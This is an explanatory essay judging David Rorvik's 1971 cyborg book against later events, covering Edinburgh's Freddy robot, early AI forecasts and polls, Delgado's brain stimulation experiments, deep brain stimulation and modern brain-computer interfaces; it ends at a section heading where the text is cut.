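# David Rorvik's forecasts of machine intelligence and brain-computer links, and how they held up

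## The book, its sources and how its forecasts can be judged

A cyborg, short for "cybernetic organism", is a living body joined to devices that take over or extend some of its functions. *As Man Becomes Machine* (1971), by the American science journalist David Rorvik, was an early survey of the idea for general readers. Rorvik reported on thinking machines, electrical links to the brain, artificial organs and limbs, and remotely operated machines, and he expected people and machines to merge. Fifty-five years later, his expectations can be compared with what happened.

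### Rorvik and his book

Rorvik, a native of Circle, Montana, earned a master's degree in journalism at Columbia University in 1967 and worked as a science writer and as a medical reporter for *Time*. (His birth date is uncertain. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Rorvik, David* gives 1 November 1946, but other accounts give 1943, which fits better with his 1966 bachelor's degree.) He was drawn to the most surprising developments in medicine. In 1969 he wrote a magazine article about a method for influencing a baby's sex, and in 1971 he and the method's inventor, Landrum Shettles, turned it into a bestselling book, *Your Baby's Sex*.

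Doubleday published the cyborg book in New York the same year. It had 209 pages of text and was subtitled *The Evolution of the Cyborg*. Librarians filed it under artificial organs, medical research and medical electronics, which make it sound more medical than its title does. Souvenir Press published it in Britain on 22 March 1973.

No copy of the book was available for this account, nor its contents page, nor any review from 1971 to 1973. What it covered has to come from people who had read it. One of them bought a British copy in a charity shop and described it in Freaky Trigger's *As Man Becomes Machine!* (2004), a blog post. That copy had a new subtitle, *The Chilling Investigation of Humanity's Robot Future*, and a blurb about living forever, fascination and terror, so the publisher clearly wanted a popular audience. The topics the blogger picked out were:

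- the "medical cyborg";
- biofeedback, in which people learn to control a bodily function by watching a live reading of it;
- telefactors, machines that copy their operator's movements at a distance;
- "total prosthesis", the replacement of the whole body by machinery that keeps the brain alive;
- an imitation brain, and a conversational household robot named FREDERICK.

Robert Freitas's *Xenology* (1979), a long speculative survey of extraterrestrial life, is a more useful source. Its reference 92 is Rorvik's book (with the name spelled "Rorvick"), so any claim followed by a 92 came from Rorvik. Readers can use these citations to recover a fair number of the experiments and predictions in Rorvik's book, usually with the name of the scientist responsible. The wording is second-hand, though, or third-hand where Rorvik was quoting someone else.

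### Where the cyborg came from

The word "cyborg" was eleven years old when Rorvik put it in his subtitle, and its first meaning was much narrower than his. Manfred Clynes, an engineer and physiologist, and Nathan Kline, a psychiatrist, coined it for *Cyborgs and Space* (1960), an article in the magazine *Astronautics*. They argued that it made more sense to alter an astronaut's body to suit space than to carry an earthly environment along. They compared an astronaut in a spaceship full of air to a fish that moves onto land in a bubble of water. The bubble bursts too easily, and a clever fish trained in physiology and engineering would instead build an instrument that let it breathe air.

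Their method depended on homeostasis, the body's unconscious regulation of its temperature, blood pressure and chemistry. They defined a cyborg as having added parts that extend this self-regulation to a new environment, and these parts must also work unconsciously. An astronaut who has to keep checking gauges and making adjustments just to stay alive becomes "a slave to the machine", they wrote, whereas the cyborg was meant to leave the person free to explore and think.

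One component already existed. It was a small capsule, developed by S. Rose, that sits under the skin and uses osmotic pressure to release a drug slowly, as little as 0.01 millilitres a day for 200 days. Experimenters had used it in rabbits and rats, and doctors had used it to give patients the anticoagulant heparin. Clynes and Kline proposed adding a sensor and a controller. To manage blood pressure, for instance:

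1. a sensor measures the astronaut's systolic pressure;
2. the controller compares it with a reference value chosen for conditions in space;
3. the difference between the two sets the dose of a drug that raises or lowers the pressure;
4. the sensor measures again.

This is a closed loop, in which the device reads a signal from the body and acts on the body in response. Clynes and Kline thought engineers could build one immediately, given the right drugs, though they conceded that someone would first have to determine the best blood pressure in space. Other proposals were much more ambitious. A radiation detector would trigger injections of protective drugs. Cooling the body would reduce the ten pounds of oxygen, fluid and food that an astronaut consumes each day. A fuel cell run in reverse would replace the lungs by splitting carbon dioxide and returning the oxygen. They admitted that some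 of this was bound to resemble science fiction.

The article also contains an early version of Rorvik's larger theme. Clynes and Kline wrote that space travel invites man to take "an active part in his own biological evolution", and that he could begin right away, "without alteration of heredity", using drugs, surgery and electronics.

Rorvik applied the word "cyborg" beyond space travel and, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Cyborgs*, popularised the idea. He called the joining of people and machines a "melding", and he foresaw a "new era of participant evolution", in which people would direct their own evolution by changing their bodies with technology. His wider meaning covered much that the 1960 definition excludes. A household robot is not attached to a body, and someone who works a telefactor steers it deliberately, not unconsciously. Biofeedback is nearly the opposite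 of what Clynes and Kline wanted, since it works by making people pay attention to a function that normally runs by itself.

Rorvik was not the only writer to stretch the term "cyborg". In *The Evolution of Cyborg Consciousness*, the anthropologist Charles Laughlin (1996) complained that many academic writers on cyborgs used the word loosely and as a metaphor, with little sense of its history in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. This matters for checking forecasts because a prediction about cyborgs can come true more easily when the word is used loosely.

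### What was already in print

D. S. Halacy published a similar book, *Cyborg* (1965), six years before Rorvik's. It was almost the same length and had a very similar subtitle, *Evolution of the Superman*. Judging by its review in *Kirkus Reviews*, Halacy also told the story as evolution, from an ape-like ancestor picking up a tool to "a man-made man with immortal life". He reported chimpanzee kidneys transplanted into people, monkey brains that survived outside the body for up to 18 hours and still responded to sights and sounds, and naval volunteers who breathed helium and oxygen at seven times normal pressure. The reviewer found the book fascinating and disquieting, and noted that Halacy declined to judge whether any of this went too far.

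So a reader in 1965 could already find the merger of people and machines, the evolutionary framing and the hope of immortality. Pulp fiction magazines of the late 1920s and 1930s had often featured living brains in mechanical bodies. David Fishlock's *Man modified* (1969) discussed the relationship between man and machine. In *Physical Control of the Mind*, José Delgado (1969) described his own experiments with radio-controlled brain implants and speculated that such implants might soon link "man to computer to man".

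Rorvik probably added the material on electronics. The examples the reviewer chose from Halacy are mostly biological: transplants, embryos, DNA, drugs and suspended animation. The passages Freitas took from Rorvik are mostly about electrodes, brain waves and robots. Those subjects were newer in 1971 and are the most interesting to check now.

### How to judge the forecasts

How silly such a book sounds is a poor test of its forecasts, because the answer depends too much on the year. In 2004 the Freaky Trigger blogger giggled at the idea of a computer that could hold an intelligent conversation, which was a fair reaction then but would be a strange one today. It is safer to judge each forecast by questions fixed beforehand: what exactly was predicted, who predicted it, by what date, and whether it happened.

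The last question can have four answers. A forecast *held* if the thing happened by the stated date, or by late 2026 if there was no date. It *held in part* if the thing arrived late, or if only some of it arrived. It *failed* if the date passed without it and nothing close has come since, or, for an undated forecast, if half a century of work has produced nothing close. It was *too vague to judge* if reasonable people could disagree, given the same facts, about whether it came true. Forecasts hedged with "may" or "might" are judged the same way, since nearly everyone used such words.

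Rorvik was a reporter, and many of the boldest claims in his book came from the people he reported on, so his forecasts need to be attributed with care. One example, which Freitas found in the book, came from M. W. Thring, who headed the mechanical engineering department at Queen Mary College in London. Thring thought that within two decades it might be possible to mass-produce robot infantrymen for as little as $10,000 each, about what it cost to train and equip a human soldier. Rorvik deserves some credit or blame, but only for choosing to pass the forecast on. Two decades from 1971 is 1991, and even a generous count from Freitas's retelling gives 1999. No army was buying mass-produced robot infantry in either year.

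Some numerical claims are harder to check than this. Freitas also cites Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research at MIT, by way of Rorvik. Minsky held that evolution under intelligent direction might run a million times faster than natural evolution, because a designer can combine separate improvements directly, while natural evolution depends on a lucky recombination of genes. Freitas's own guess was ten thousand to a hundred thousand times. One of his examples was horse breeding. Stablemen had needed 300 years to produce a tiny horse much like the ancient Eohippus, reversing some 30 million years of natural change, a ratio of 100,000. But that ratio applies to the size of horses, and measuring the lifting power of machines or the memory of computers would give a different one. Minsky's reasoning is sensible, but his figure of a million can't be tested until someone specifies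 what to measure.

The book's most general forecast, the "new era of participant evolution", is even harder to judge, because it has no date and it is unclear what would have to happen for it to be true. The phrase is Rorvik's, but the idea goes back to Clynes and Kline.

Suppose that fitting a patient with a pacemaker is enough. Then the era had begun before 1971, and Rorvik was describing the present. Suppose instead that healthy people must alter their bodies in order to live somewhere new, which is what Clynes and Kline had in mind. Then it has barely started, and astronauts in 2026 still bring their air with them, like the fish with its water. Or suppose that "evolution" has its usual biological sense of inherited change in a population. Then no implant counts, however clever, because nobody passes a pacemaker on to their children. (Freitas managed to add a further meaning. His "participative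 evolution" begins when a species hands control to an artificial intellect and machines start directing their own development.)

The forecast is true, false or irrelevant depending on how one reads the phrase, and the wording doesn't make clear which reading to use. It was therefore too vague to judge by the test above. It may still have been a good slogan, but Rorvik's record as a forecaster has to be judged on more specific claims.

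### The cloning affair

Rorvik is best known today for a different book, which raises a question about the reliability of this one. In *In His Image: The Cloning of a Man* (1978), he wrote that a wealthy businessman, whom he called Max, had asked him in 1973 to find scientists to clone him. By Rorvik's account, he assembled a team that worked for several years at a secret laboratory. He wrote that the scientists moved the nucleus of one of Max's body cells into a human egg and implanted the result in a surrogate mother called Sparrow, who gave birth to a healthy boy. Rorvik said he had promised to protect everyone's identity, and he told readers that the book did not prove the story.

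The *New York Post* put the story on its front page on 3 March 1978, before publication. Most scientists didn't believe it. Nobody cloned a mammal from an adult's cell until Dolly the sheep in 1996.

Derek Bromhall, a British scientist, then sued the publisher, J. B. Lippincott, for $7 million. He said that the book was a hoax and that it used his name and parts of his doctoral thesis without permission. Rorvik refused to identify Max or to produce evidence that the child existed, and in a pretrial ruling Judge John Fullam found the book to be "a fraud and a hoax". When the case came to trial in 1982, on the reduced charge of invasion of privacy, Lippincott settled. It paid $100,000 and stated publicly that the book was a hoax. Rorvik has denied that it was a hoax. He defended the book in the magazine *Omni* in 1980, and he refused to join the settlement or contribute to it.

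The scandal seems to have helped the older book. Pocket reissued Rorvik's account of the cyborg in paperback in November 1978, eight months after the *Post* story, and the timing was probably not a coincidence.

The cloning affair is a good reason to distrust anything in *As Man Becomes Machine* that rests on Rorvik's word alone, such as a conversation or a demonstration that only he witnessed. Most of what later writers took from the 1971 book does not. Its scientists have real names and addresses, which the cloning story lacked, and they published their own work, so readers can check what Rorvik says about Delgado, for example, against Delgado's own writing. Freitas credits Rorvik for a report that Robert White, in Cleveland, kept several monkey brains alive outside the body, but Halacy had already described experiments of that sort in 1965. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction also distinguishes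 between the two books, calling the cloning book "pseudo-nonfiction" and the cyborg book "a useful study" of its field at the time.

The forecasts are even safer to use in one respect, because whether a prediction comes true doesn't depend on the honesty of the person who printed it. A dishonest reporter could only misstate who made the prediction.

A subtler worry is that a popular book may exaggerate a real experiment. Rorvik reported that the neurophysiologist Grey Walter had built a device in Bristol that let people change the picture on a television screen using their brain signals. Freitas, retelling this, wrote that they did it "by sheer force of thought". Walter's own publications can settle whether the device existed, but judging a forecast about linking brains to computers depends on the separate question of how much thought the device could read.

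## Thinking machines and robots

Rorvik expected machines to talk and reason as well as move. Besides the imitation brain and the talking household robot FREDERICK, Freaky Trigger found in his book a prediction that robots might someday replace factory workers. FREDERICK was also supposed to play chess. The letters stood for Family Robot for Entertainment, Discussion, Education, the Retrieval of Information and the Collation of Knowledge. (FREDERICK could apparently double as an occasional table, though that may be the blogger's joke.)

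### FREDERICK and Freddy

FREDERICK was almost certainly based on a real project. Donald Michie, a wartime codebreaker at Bletchley Park, started a small research group in an Edinburgh flat in 1963, and by the end of the decade it was building a robot called Freddy. According to National Museums Scotland, which now displays the robot, Michie said in 2002 that the name came from a phrase beginning "Friendly Robot for Education, Discussion and Entertainment" and ending with the same words about information and knowledge as Rorvik's. Two people are very unlikely to have invented that phrase separately.

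The museum adds that no official record explains the choice of name. Michie explained it some thirty years late, but Rorvik's book had printed the long version in the early 1970s, which is evidence that Michie didn't make it up afterwards.

The robot's duties also sound like those Michie predicted. The Herald quotes his prediction of services that would answer questions about "the restaurants in our locality or politics in Paraguay", followed by a games opponent and a quiz master. Rorvik was therefore probably reporting Michie's forecast of a conversational family robot, although the only evidence for this is the name and the duties.

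The robot that existed when Rorvik was writing was far simpler. Freddy I, which the group built between 1969 and 1971, had a camera, bump sensors and a round platform that it pushed about on steel balls. It could recognise irregular objects, such as a cup. The group had first tried simulating the world inside a computer but, as Ambler (2009) recalls in *Robot memories*, decided that building a robot with cameras would be much easier.

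### How Freddy assembled a toy car

By 1973 a later Freddy could put together a wooden toy from a heap of parts. It had two television cameras and a hand that hung over a movable table. *A Versatile Computer-Controlled Assembly System* (Ambler, Barrow and colleagues, 1973) describes how the team taught it. An operator placed each part under the overhead camera several times, in every position it could rest in, and the program built up a description of its outline and holes. A programmer then typed in commands to pick the part up, turn it over if necessary and set it down in a standard place. This took about two hours for half a dozen parts, and programming the assembly itself took about another four.

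After that, the robot worked alone:

1. The side camera found bright shapes on the dark table, and the overhead camera took a closer picture of each one.
2. The program compared each shape's outline and holes with its stored descriptions. When it found a match, the hand picked up the part and moved it to its standard place.
3. The program treated any shape it couldn't recognise as a heap. The hand pulled at a part that stuck out or, failing that, grabbed the heap halfway up. As a last resort it ploughed straight through. Then the cameras looked again.
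4. Once all the parts were in place, the hand fitted them together by touch, using a small vice.

Freddy planned only a little. During the sorting, the program kept checking what was left to do and chose the next job from that, so it could recover from a fumbled grip. During the assembly, it followed a fixed sequence written by the programmer, without using the cameras, and could not recover from an accident.

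Ambler and colleagues report that the robot took an hour or two to build a toy car, a toy ship or a set of rings on a peg, and succeeded about nine times out of ten. It also built the car and the ship from a single heap of 13 mixed parts. The University of Edinburgh's *Edinburgh Freddy Robot (Mid 1960s to 1981)* gives about 16 hours for building both, much longer than the times for each toy alone would suggest. It attributes the robot's slow movement to the computers of the day. The main one had at most about 0.4 megabytes of memory.

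This was impressive engineering, but far from a family robot. The team had wanted Freddy to do a few tasks roughly as well as a five-year-old, and found that five-year-olds were more capable than they had assumed. When they taught it to put scattered pieces into a box, it tried to put the box away too.

### The Lighthill report

Michie's group lost much of its support just as the assembly work succeeded. Howe (2007), in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University*, traces this loss to a feud among the senior researchers over what the field was for. News of the feud reached their main sponsor, the Science Research Council, which asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review artificial intelligence as a whole.

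In his report of early 1973, Lighthill supported work on automation and on computer models of the brain and mind, but strongly criticized basic research in robotics and language. According to Powell's *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (2023), he wanted to move money from "building robots" to industrial and biomedical uses, and he singled out Michie's research for criticism. Michie was defiant, writing in a letter that Lighthill "should either (1) be for us, or (2) get with it".

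Neither happened. After a university committee reported in 1974, Edinburgh reorganised the field into a single department, with a separate unit for Michie. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, one of the founders, left for Sussex. Howe describes a massive loss of confidence among British academics that lasted a decade, until a 1983 government programme restored funding. The department then grew from 4 academic staff to 15.

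The damage abroad is less clear. Howe thinks American confidence suffered too, though less. However, Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, cites a history by the AI researcher Nils Nilsson that describes 1975 to 1985 as "boomtimes", with overall funding holding up. Lighthill's report therefore can't fully explain why FREDERICK was never built, since American laboratories had more money and didn't build one either.

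### Chess, conversation and the imitation brain

The chess forecast held easily, because FREDERICK only had to play the game, and programs could already do that in 1971. Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, had made a much bolder prediction in 1957, that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, forty years later, in 1997.

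Deep Blue relied mainly on a method that *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973) had already described. The program looks ahead as many moves as it can, gives each position it reaches a rough score, and works backwards, assuming both sides will choose their best moves. This is very different from imitating a brain, because a human champion examines few positions and relies on recognising patterns, while the machine examines millions and needs no information beyond the board. Some early researchers had hoped that building a program capable of great chess would reveal the core of human thought, but the work mostly produced knowledge about how to play chess.

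Conversation was much harder, and Michie explained why with an example from Terry Winograd, who had written a program that discussed a small world of its own. If councilmen refused some women a permit for a demonstration because "they" feared violence, readers see at once that "they" means the councilmen, but if the reason was that "they" advocated revolution, it means the women. Readers can tell only because they know something about councils, demonstrations and politics. Michie concluded that a machine might need to know anything the author of a text knew.

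Researchers spent years trying to write such knowledge into programs by hand before they finally succeeded by training programs on text. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside a large language model until it is good at predicting the next word in an enormous collection of writing, and further training makes it useful in conversation. Its artificial neurons are loosely based on biology, but researchers didn't have to copy a brain to build it, and it needs far more text than a person could read in a lifetime.

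The forecast of intelligent conversation therefore came true about half a century after the book was published. The forecast of an "imitation brain" is too vague to judge. The term could mean an artificial neural network or a working copy of a particular brain, and it is unclear from the surviving description which Rorvik meant.

### Robots in factories and homes

Robots had already begun replacing factory workers by 1971, so Rorvik was hardly making a forecast. In 1961, a car factory started using Unimate, a robot that George Devol and Joseph Engelberger developed for unpleasant jobs such as welding and moving hot metal. The International Federation of Robotics, in *World Robotics 2025*, counted 542,000 new industrial robots installed in 2024 and more than 4.6 million in operation. The forecast held in part, because robots have taken over some factory jobs. If Rorvik meant that they would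 replace factory workers in general, they have not, since factories still employ people in very large numbers.

Household robots have been slower to arrive, and Michie's article gives a good explanation. He argued that people think of chess as hard and walking around as easy because everyone is a grandmaster at walking around and has forgotten the practice it took. He also compared the Apollo guidance computer with a machine sent to the tobacconist's and back. The Moon trip is easier because a few equations describe everything the spacecraft has to deal with, while the machine on the errand may meet a locked door, a blocked staircase or bad weather. Simon had similarly expected in 1960 that people would keep their greatest advantage over machines in rough, irregular surroundings and in face-to-face work. John McCarthy, who led AI research at Stanford, was more cautious about dates. A 1978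 article reported his view that domestic robots were "anywhere from five to 500 years away".

Shops have sold robot vacuum cleaners for more than twenty years, but general household robots are only now coming to market. In October 2025, 1X began taking orders for Neo, a $20,000 humanoid meant to do chores, with deliveries planned for 2026. If Neo hasn't been trained to do a chore, a 1X employee can steer it remotely, which makes it partly a telefactor.

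The FREDERICK forecast was partly right. Phones now offer almost all the functions in its name (entertainment, discussion, education, finding information), but the robot meant to house them is still expensive and needs help.

### When machines would match people

Rorvik's talking robot would not have looked absurd to experts. In 1972, sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or near the field answered a poll that Michie published the following year. One question asked how long it would take to build a computing system with intelligence at the level of an adult human. Muehlhauser gives the results:

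| Expected wait from 1972 | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% |
| More than 50 years | 42% |

More than a quarter of these researchers expected something far more capable than FREDERICK by 1992. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that Michie said very little about how the poll worked, and nobody seems to have asked respondents how confident they were. The poll is still better evidence of what the field believed than the magazines of the day. In 1970 *Life* quoted Marvin Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article contained obvious errors. Rorvik quoted Minsky too, so his quotations deserve some caution.

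The poll's predictions looked fairly good for a long time. Grace (2015) noted in *Michie and overoptimism* that almost three quarters of them had not yet been proved wrong. But the fifty-year mark passed in 2022, when chatbots were impressive yet still fell well short of a capable adult at many kinds of work, so 59% of the respondents were too optimistic. The 42% who expected a longer wait were right, even if machines have caught up since.

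Machines' abilities are so uneven that it is hard to say whether they have caught up. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about how sharply waves can focus that had been open since 1991. OpenAI (2026) published the proof, along with a version that a computer can check, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The following month the research group Epoch AI (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported how six recent models did on tasks drawn from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, although two matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks the models tended to recycle existing ideas, stop at their first attempt and overlook the findings that mattered most. Anyone who gives a single date for "adult human level" is assuming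 that a machine's abilities will all arrive together, which has not happened.

### Warnings about machines

The readers who describe *As Man Becomes Machine* mention no warning that machines might surpass people or escape their control. The word "chilling" in its British subtitle is weak evidence of what Rorvik thought.

If Rorvik did leave the subject out, he missed something that researchers were already discussing. In a 1966 paper, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote about machines that would be cleverer than any person and raised the possibility that humanity would become redundant. In his poll, Michie asked about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half the respondents called it negligible, but most of the others called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming".

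Michie also organised a meeting on the subject at Lake Como in June 1972, which Powell has reconstructed from archives. McCarthy told the group that it was "too early to speculate", but they still drew up a list of dangers, which has held up well. It included losing control of systems too complex to understand, cut-throat international competition, and new tools for "political megalomaniacs". Michie had first planned to discuss only threats, but by the time of the meeting the agenda also included benefits. Powell suspects that the approaching Lighthill report contributed to the change, since researchers about to lose their funding had good reason to promote the uses of their work.

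The group also thought that people might merge with intelligent computers, which was Rorvik's favourite idea, and form "mixed societies". They listed this separately from the dangers, as something people would disagree about.

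## Direct links between brains and computers

Merging people with computers requires signals to pass between the brain and the machine. By 1971 researchers could do this crudely in both directions. They could change movement, feeling or behaviour by passing small currents through electrodes in the brain, and they could record the brain's electrical activity. Rorvik reported on both, and on biofeedback, and expected the result to be a "melding" of people and machines.

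### Rorvik's forecast and Delgado's

Rorvik gave no date for his "melding", and it is unclear how close a link he meant. Delgado's 1969 forecast of a link from "man to computer to man" was more specific. He expected it in the near future, through the stimoceiver, his radio device that stimulated the brain and transmitted its electrical activity.

The phrase sounds like telepathy, but Delgado had something more practical in mind. He described how a closed loop might stop an epileptic seizure:

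1. Electrodes in the brain pick up the abnormal activity that comes before a seizure.
2. The stimoceiver sends the signal by radio to a distant computer.
3. The computer recognises the pattern and sends a radio signal back.
4. The stimoceiver stimulates an area of the brain that inhibits the seizure.

Delgado thought it highly improbable that anyone could record one person's thoughts and trigger related thoughts in someone else, because too little was known about how the brain codes information. He deserves the credit for this forecast, even if Rorvik repeated it.

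Rorvik's example of using signals from the brain was Grey Walter's device for changing a television picture. Walter had found in 1964 that a slow wave builds up in the brain when a person expects to act, and the device probably responded to that wave. If so, it could detect that someone was about to change the picture but not which picture they wanted, so it conveyed about as much information as a push-button.

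### The bull and the chimpanzee

In Delgado's early experiments, wires ran from the electrodes through the skin to bulky machines, so his subjects could hardly move. The stimoceiver used radio instead, and could stimulate three points in the brain and record from three. Short wires still came out through the scalp and could let in infection, so his laboratory also built a stimulator that sat entirely under the skin. The implant had no battery and drew its power and instructions from a radio coil held against the skin.

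*The Forgotten Era of Brain Chips* (Horgan, 2005) reports that Delgado put electrodes in about 25 people, most of whom had schizophrenia or epilepsy. Stimulation made one patient's fist clench even when he tried to stop it. Another patient turned his head from side to side whenever Delgado stimulated him, and explained that he was looking for his slippers.

Delgado's most famous subject was a fighting bull with a stimoceiver connected to its caudate nucleus, a region involved in controlling movement. In 1963, he stood in a ring with the bull at a ranch in Córdoba, Spain. When it charged, Delgado pressed a button, and the bull skidded to a halt a few feet away. Delgado suggested that he had switched off its aggression, but critics replied that he had only forced it to turn left.

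The critics' simpler explanation is that the current made the bull turn, and a turning bull can't keep charging, however angry it is. Delgado had chosen a brain region that affects movement. The famous charge can't show which explanation is right, because the bull would have stopped under either. Delgado could have tested his explanation by checking whether the bull still attacked under a current too weak to disturb its walking.

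Delgado thought his experiment on a chimpanzee called Paddy was more important, and he was probably right. Paddy's amygdala, a region involved in emotion, regularly produced short bursts of activity called spindles. Each time a computer detected one, it triggered stimulation of another region, which gave her an unpleasant sensation. The number of spindles had halved after two hours and fallen by 99% within six days.

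Delgado's team published this working closed loop between a brain and a computer in 1970, the year before Rorvik's book. Paddy also became quieter, less attentive and less motivated, so the unpleasant stimulation may have subdued her in general instead of teaching her brain to avoid one signal. Delgado still hoped that the method could treat epilepsy and panic attacks.

### Biofeedback

Biofeedback, which needed no surgery, was fashionable in 1971. *The Birth of Biofeedback* (Moss, 1998) traces it to research in the late 1960s. In a session described in *Time*, a woman sat in a dim room with electrodes on her scalp. A blue light came on whenever her brain produced alpha waves, which usually accompany relaxed alertness, and she tried to keep the light on.

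People could buy a portable biofeedback trainer for $300 or less, and Time's *Behavior* section counted a dozen brands. Xerox was looking into biofeedback as a way to encourage creativity. Defense researchers were reportedly considering whether captured agents could use alpha waves to fool lie detectors.

In a 1971 paper from a Navy laboratory, *Intensity and Coherence Contours During Self-Regulated High Alpha Activity*, Horo, Naitoh and Johnson called it generally accepted that people could learn to raise their alpha activity above its resting level. But in 1973 David Paskewitz and Martin Orne found that training helped in a lit room and made no difference in total darkness. Looking at things suppresses alpha waves, so people may simply have been learning to ignore what they saw.

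The medical results have been disappointing too. A 2024 review pooled 38 randomised trials of brain-wave training for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and found no meaningful benefit when the people rating the symptoms probably didn't know who had received the training.

Biofeedback failed as a way to gain special mental powers, but it was more useful as a step towards brain-computer interfaces, which turn recorded brain activity into commands. Keiper (2006) points out in *The Age of Neuroelectronics* that many builders of these interfaces use essentially the same technique. The user watches a live result, now a moving cursor, and learns to change it.

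### Signals into the brain

Treatment by brain stimulation stalled after the early 1970s. It revived in the 1980s, when French doctors found that an electrode in the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, could stop the tremor of Parkinson's disease. In this treatment, now called deep brain stimulation, a surgeon places a thin electrode in the brain and runs a wire under the skin to a pulse generator in the chest. A doctor can adjust the pulses by remote control. US regulators approved the treatment for tremor in 1997. According to Keiper, more than 30,000 people had received it by 2006. The total is now roughly 200,000.

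Deep brain stimulation works well for many people with Parkinson's disease. In an American trial with 255 patients, published in 2009, those who received stimulators gained an average of 4.6 hours a day in which they could move well. Patients who received only drugs and other standard care gained none. The surgery also had serious risks, and one patient died of a brain haemorrhage.

These stimulators run continuously, whatever the brain is doing. Regulators approved a closed-loop device for epilepsy, like the one Delgado had envisioned, in 2013. Made by NeuroPace, it sits in the skull, detects patterns that a doctor has chosen, and responds with brief pulses where the seizures begin. In its main trial, surgeons implanted it in 191 people but at first switched on the stimulation for only about half. Seizures fell by 38% in that half and 17% in the others.

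After nine years the typical reduction was 75%. That figure is less reliable because by then everyone was receiving stimulation and patients who had not benefited were more likely to have left.

Delgado's forecast was very accurate about the method. The main difference is that the computer now fits in the patient's head instead of filling a distant room. But 44 years is long for the "near future", so by the standard used here the forecast held in part.

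Closed-loop stimulation for Parkinson's disease is newer. The device measures a brain rhythm that tends to change with the patient's symptoms, and adjusts the current to match. In 2024 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco tested this on four patients and roughly halved the time they spent with their most troublesome symptom. A larger trial found that most patients did about as well as on continuous stimulation, so it is uncertain how much the closed loop adds for most people. US regulators approved the method in 2025.

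### The fear of behaviour control

Many people who read about Delgado's experiments were less interested in treating epilepsy than worried about the power to control people. Torrey (1969), in *This Date in UCSF History*, used the experiments to illustrate how machines might control the mind. In 1972 the psychiatrist Peter Breggin called Delgado "the great apologist for technologic totalitarianism". Strangers accused Delgado of secretly putting stimoceivers in their heads, and one woman he had never met sued him and Yale for $1 million.

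Delgado had encouraged some of this by calling for a "psychocivilized society", and other researchers made matters worse. Vernon Mark and Frank Ervin suggested that brain stimulation or surgery might make black rioters in American cities less violent. Robert Heath, at Tulane University, tried to change a gay man's sexual orientation by stimulating his brain.

Stimulation can change a person. In 2004 Dutch doctors described a man whose stimulator relieved his severe Parkinson's disease but made him manic. They could not find a setting that relieved his symptoms without making him manic. While the stimulator was off and his judgement was intact, he chose to have it switched back on and live in a psychiatric hospital.

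Controlling a whole population is much harder, because every person would need brain surgery and then repeated adjustments by a specialist. Delgado also found that the same patient could respond differently on different days, and he said that stimulation could raise or lower aggression but not direct it at a chosen target.

Trials of brain stimulation for depression show that doctors are far from able to control moods at will. In one trial with 90 patients, 20% of those receiving stimulation had improved substantially after six months, compared with 17% of those whose devices were switched off. If specialists can't reliably improve the moods of volunteers who badly want to feel better, a government would have little hope of controlling people who resist.

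Mass behaviour control therefore failed as a forecast, and Delgado was right to call it improbable. There is no evidence that Rorvik predicted it.

### Signals out of the brain

Electrodes on the scalp pick up the combined activity of a great many cells. Keiper compares this to standing outside a neighbour's noisy dinner party where the guests speak a foreign language. A listener can judge the mood but can't follow the conversation. Electrodes inside the brain are more like microphones on the table, though they pick up only a few of the guests.

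Most implants that control a cursor work roughly as follows:

1. Electrodes in the area that controls movement record the electrical pulses of nearby cells.
2. A computer counts the pulses at each electrode many times a second.
3. During training, the user tries to make movements shown on a screen, and a program called a decoder learns which counts go with which movement.
4. The decoder then turns new counts into a direction and speed for the cursor, or into a click.

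The user doesn't need to be able to move, because the brain still produces these signals when injury or disease stops them from reaching the muscles.

In 1974 Time's *Science* section described a woman who steered a dot around a screen by thinking about its movements. Lawrence Pinneo had built the system at the Stanford Research Institute. Implants followed in the late 1990s, when Philip Kennedy gave one to Johnny Ray, who had lost almost all movement after a stroke. Ray learned to move a cursor with it. In 2004 a project called BrainGate implanted 96 electrodes in Matthew Nagle, who was paralysed from the neck down. He used them to open e-mail and to open and close an artificial hand.

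People with brain implants later controlled robot arms. In 2012 BrainGate researchers reported that Cathy Hutchinson, nearly 15 years after a stroke, had used one to lift a bottle of coffee and drink. At the University of Pittsburgh, Nathan Copeland had electrodes in both the movement and touch areas of his brain, so he could move a robot arm and feel pressure on its fingers. The sense of touch cut the typical time he took to pick up and move an object from about 21 seconds to 10. This setup came close to a literal link from man to computer to man, except that the signals began and ended in the same person's brain.

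The decoders used to need frequent retraining because the recorded signals drift from day to day. In 2025 a team in San Francisco reported that a paralysed man had controlled a robot arm for seven months with only minor adjustments.

Speech decoding has improved fastest. The decoder identifies the sounds a person is trying to make, and a language model predicts the most likely words. In 2023 a Stanford team decoded 62 words a minute from a woman who could no longer speak clearly, but got about one word in four wrong. In 2025 researchers at the University of California, Davis, reported that Casey Harrell, who has the paralysing disease ALS, had used his implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years. He averaged 56 words a minute, and in formal tests the system got fewer than 1% of words wrong.

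Other work in 2025 and 2026 went beyond this. The Davis team turned Harrell's brain signals directly into a synthetic voice almost without delay, though listeners understood only a little over half the words. BrainGate researchers had two paralysed people type by trying to move their fingers on an imaginary keyboard. The faster one typed 22 words a minute, with fewer than 2% of words wrong.

Stanford researchers also decoded sentences that four people only imagined saying, with up to 74% accuracy. Their work raises a fear nearly opposite to Breggin's, that a machine might read private thoughts rather than implant them. The researchers tested a safeguard that kept the decoder off until the user imagined a password.

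Very few people have any of these implants. A review of clinical trials counted 67 participants up to the end of 2023. Neuralink, which makes a wireless implant with more than a thousand electrodes, reported 21 users in January 2026. The worldwide total is therefore probably in the low hundreds at most, and nearly all of these people are paralysed or have lost their speech.

### How fast the links are

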